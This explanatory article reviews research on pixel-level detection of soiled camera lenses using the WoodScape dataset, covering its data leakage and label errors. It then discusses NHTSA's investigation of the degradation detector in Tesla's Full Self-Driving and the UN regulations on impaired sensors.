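WoodScape, the public dataset of real soiled images, labels each pixel as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. Earlier soiling detectors divided each image into square tiles and gave each tile one label, but coarse tiles can hide important detail. One earlier network used tiles of 64 by 64 pixels, each wider than a pedestrian appears at 20 m in the driving camera from the first section. Beránek and colleagues instead treated soiling as a segmentation task, labelling each pixel.

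Beránek and colleagues tested nine segmentation networks. The best, FPNet, labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly and the weakest 91.2%. TiledSoilingNet, an earlier network with much finer tiles of 4 by 4 pixels, reached 87.4%. This comparison favours segmentation but isn't conclusive, because the scores come from different images, and Beránek and colleagues themselves say the results are not directly comparable. TiledSoilingNet's developers at Valeo, a car-parts supplier, had all 76,448 images in the dataset, whereas Beránek and colleagues had only the 5,000 that Valeo had published.

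The order of the best segmentation networks is uncertain too. FPNet's accuracy varied between 93.5% and 94.5% when only the size of its encoder, the part that extracts features from the image, was changed. The next six networks all scored within 1.5 points of FPNet.

Another problem is that Valeo's original division of the public images, into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, put frames of the same scene in both sets. WoodScape typically contains seven or eight consecutive frames of each scene from the same camera, and a dried splash stays in the same place from one frame to the next. A network could therefore memorise the splash's shape from a training image and recognise it in a test image, but might do much worse on a new splash. This data leakage usually makes test scores too high.

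Beránek and colleagues removed the leak by keeping each sequence entirely in either the training set (4,503 images) or the test set (497 images). They didn't train the same network on both the old and new splits, so they can't say how much the leak had raised earlier scores. Their finding also doesn't show that TiledSoilingNet's score was too high, since its developers used the full dataset. At seven or eight frames per scene, the new test set covers only about 65 scenes, so it has far fewer than 497 independent examples.

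The labels are another source of error. In a manual inspection, the researchers found 685 images with plainly wrong labels, such as an annotation that stops partway across the picture. The boundary between transparent and semi-transparent soiling was ambiguous in 519 images. In about 1,375, the annotators had used the classes inconsistently, calling the same scene transparent in one image and semi-transparent in another. If these groups don't overlap, they make up about half of the public images.

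Wrong labels in the test set can lower the score of a good detector. If 10% of the test pixels are mislabeled, a perfect detector reaches only 90% accuracy, and a network that has learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes may score higher. When Beránek and colleagues removed flawed images from the training data, accuracy stayed about the same until the strictest selection, where it dropped for most of the networks. That selection had only a third as many training pixels, which may explain the drop. They didn't correct the test labels, so the experiment can't show whether cleaner training data produces a better detector of real dirt.

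The leak and the wrong labels push scores in opposite directions, and nobody can correct an old score without retesting the network. Pixel accuracy is also a poor measure of safety. The blob of mud from the first section is big enough to hide a pedestrian but covers less than 3% of a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel image, so a detector that labelled the entire image clear would score over 97%.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

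The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, detects in time that the car's cameras can't see well enough. FSD is a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to perceive the road, and the driver must supervise it. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, which it lists in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In one of them, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

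On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. NHTSA summarized the first stage in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and opened the engineering analysis with a second document of the same title. The table compares the two opening documents.

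| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (estimated) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes with injuries | 1 | 2 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged failure | FSD does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | The degradation detector does not recognise reduced visibility and warn the driver |

The number of vehicles grew partly because the second document includes the 2025 and 2026 model years. The number covers vehicles with FSD, whether or not the detector has failed in them.

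The injury figures are inconsistent, because two crashes with injuries should mean at least two injured people. This probably explains why some news reports give one injury crash and others two. NHTSA doesn't explain the discrepancy. It may have begun to count the fatal crash as an injury crash, which it didn't do in 2024, or it may have received a report of an injury that didn't say how many people were hurt. The documents therefore support one death and at least one injury.

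### What NHTSA alleges about the detector

The last row of the table shows that the investigation has moved from FSD's general behaviour to its degradation detector. Tesla introduced this detector after it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. According to NHTSA, the detector either failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras in the crashes it reviewed, or gave an alert only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more similar crashes, and in each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

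Tesla began to develop an updated detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is weaker than saying the update would have prevented them, because the driver would still have had to react to an earlier alert in time. The analysis also suggests that the update might have made no difference in the other six. When NHTSA opened the new stage, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also has concerns about the updated detector.

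Nobody can calculate the detector's miss rate from these nine crashes, because they leave out most of its successes. If the detector warned a driver in fog and the driver took over, there was no crash to report. The count of nine may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged.

The figures that would answer the question are among those that NHTSA demanded from Tesla in July 2026. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks for true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the detector, and for the threshold at which each one triggers. It also asks for the time at each step of a warning:

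- from when something that obscures the view first appears until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
- from first detection until the alert to the driver
- from the alert until FSD disengages.

A long delay in recognising the glare would point to a weak detector. If the system recognises the glare quickly but issues the alert late, better image recognition won't solve the problem.

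NHTSA says that in 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and is asking Tesla for the reasons and any safety tests. Without the chime, false alarms are less annoying, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen is more likely to miss a correct alert. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that the drivers may not have known that poor visibility was impairing FSD or that they had to intervene.

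The agency is mainly interested in conditions the car can't clear, such as dust, fog and glare, so the case reveals little about dirty lenses. In its letter, however, the agency does ask about a December 2024 update that changed how FSD cleans its cameras and handles obstructions.

### Tesla's position

Little of Tesla's defence is public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its answers secret permanently, because competitors could use them to improve their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for all of a later response, so no public version exists.

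NHTSA quotes a post in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a claim that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare. If this means that the network reads the sensor's values before the image processor changes them, it could preserve some detail in dark and bright areas, but it couldn't recover detail lost to clipped highlights or hidden by dense dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description and test results.

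Tesla's broader argument is based on crash rates. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), the company reports about 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Even if that comparison is fair, it combines all conditions, so a system could have fewer crashes overall and still warn too late in glare.

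Radar could have provided a cross-check when the cameras couldn't see. Tesla gave NHTSA a document called "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has asked for the tests and internal discussions behind it. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, but the title alone doesn't show the test results.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about the crashes, photon counting and the radar document. The case was still an engineering analysis in mid-October, when Digital Trends published *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), a review of the investigations of Tesla. NHTSA had not established a defect, and its claims about the detector remain allegations.

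### What UN regulations require

Two United Nations regulations, which many countries outside the US apply when they approve new vehicles, deal with impaired sensors. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car without the driver having to watch the road. Such a system must have strategies to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten its sensors' range. The regulation's examples include preventing the system from switching on, returning control to the driver, and slowing down when visibility is too low. The system must also check its own performance, for instance by confirming that it has detected an object at least as far away as its declared range since the car was started.

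If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the system must normally wait at least 10 seconds before starting a manoeuvre to stop the car safely. At 30 m/s, the car covers 300 m in that time. A system can't drive that far safely if its only forward camera has just stopped providing usable images, so it needs another sensor or a detector that detects the problem early. The regulation lets the car start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure.

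UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, in which the driver remains responsible and must supervise, as with FSD (Supervised). It requires the system to detect and respond to failures that affect its safe operation, and lists sensor blockage and misalignment as examples. A lens covered in mud fits this description. Glare and fog fit better under the separate rules on system boundaries, the limits within which the manufacturer designed the system to assist the driver.

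Neither regulation sets a maximum miss rate for the detector or a time limit for detecting a dirty lens. The manufacturer has to explain its approach, and the approval authority judges whether that approach is adequate. Two approved cars could therefore differ widely in how soon they warn the driver about the same smudge.

The US doesn't use this approval system. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it suspects a defect, often after crashes. In Europe, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW gave FSD (Supervised) provisional approval in April 2026, and Digital Trends expects an EU-wide vote in December at the earliest.
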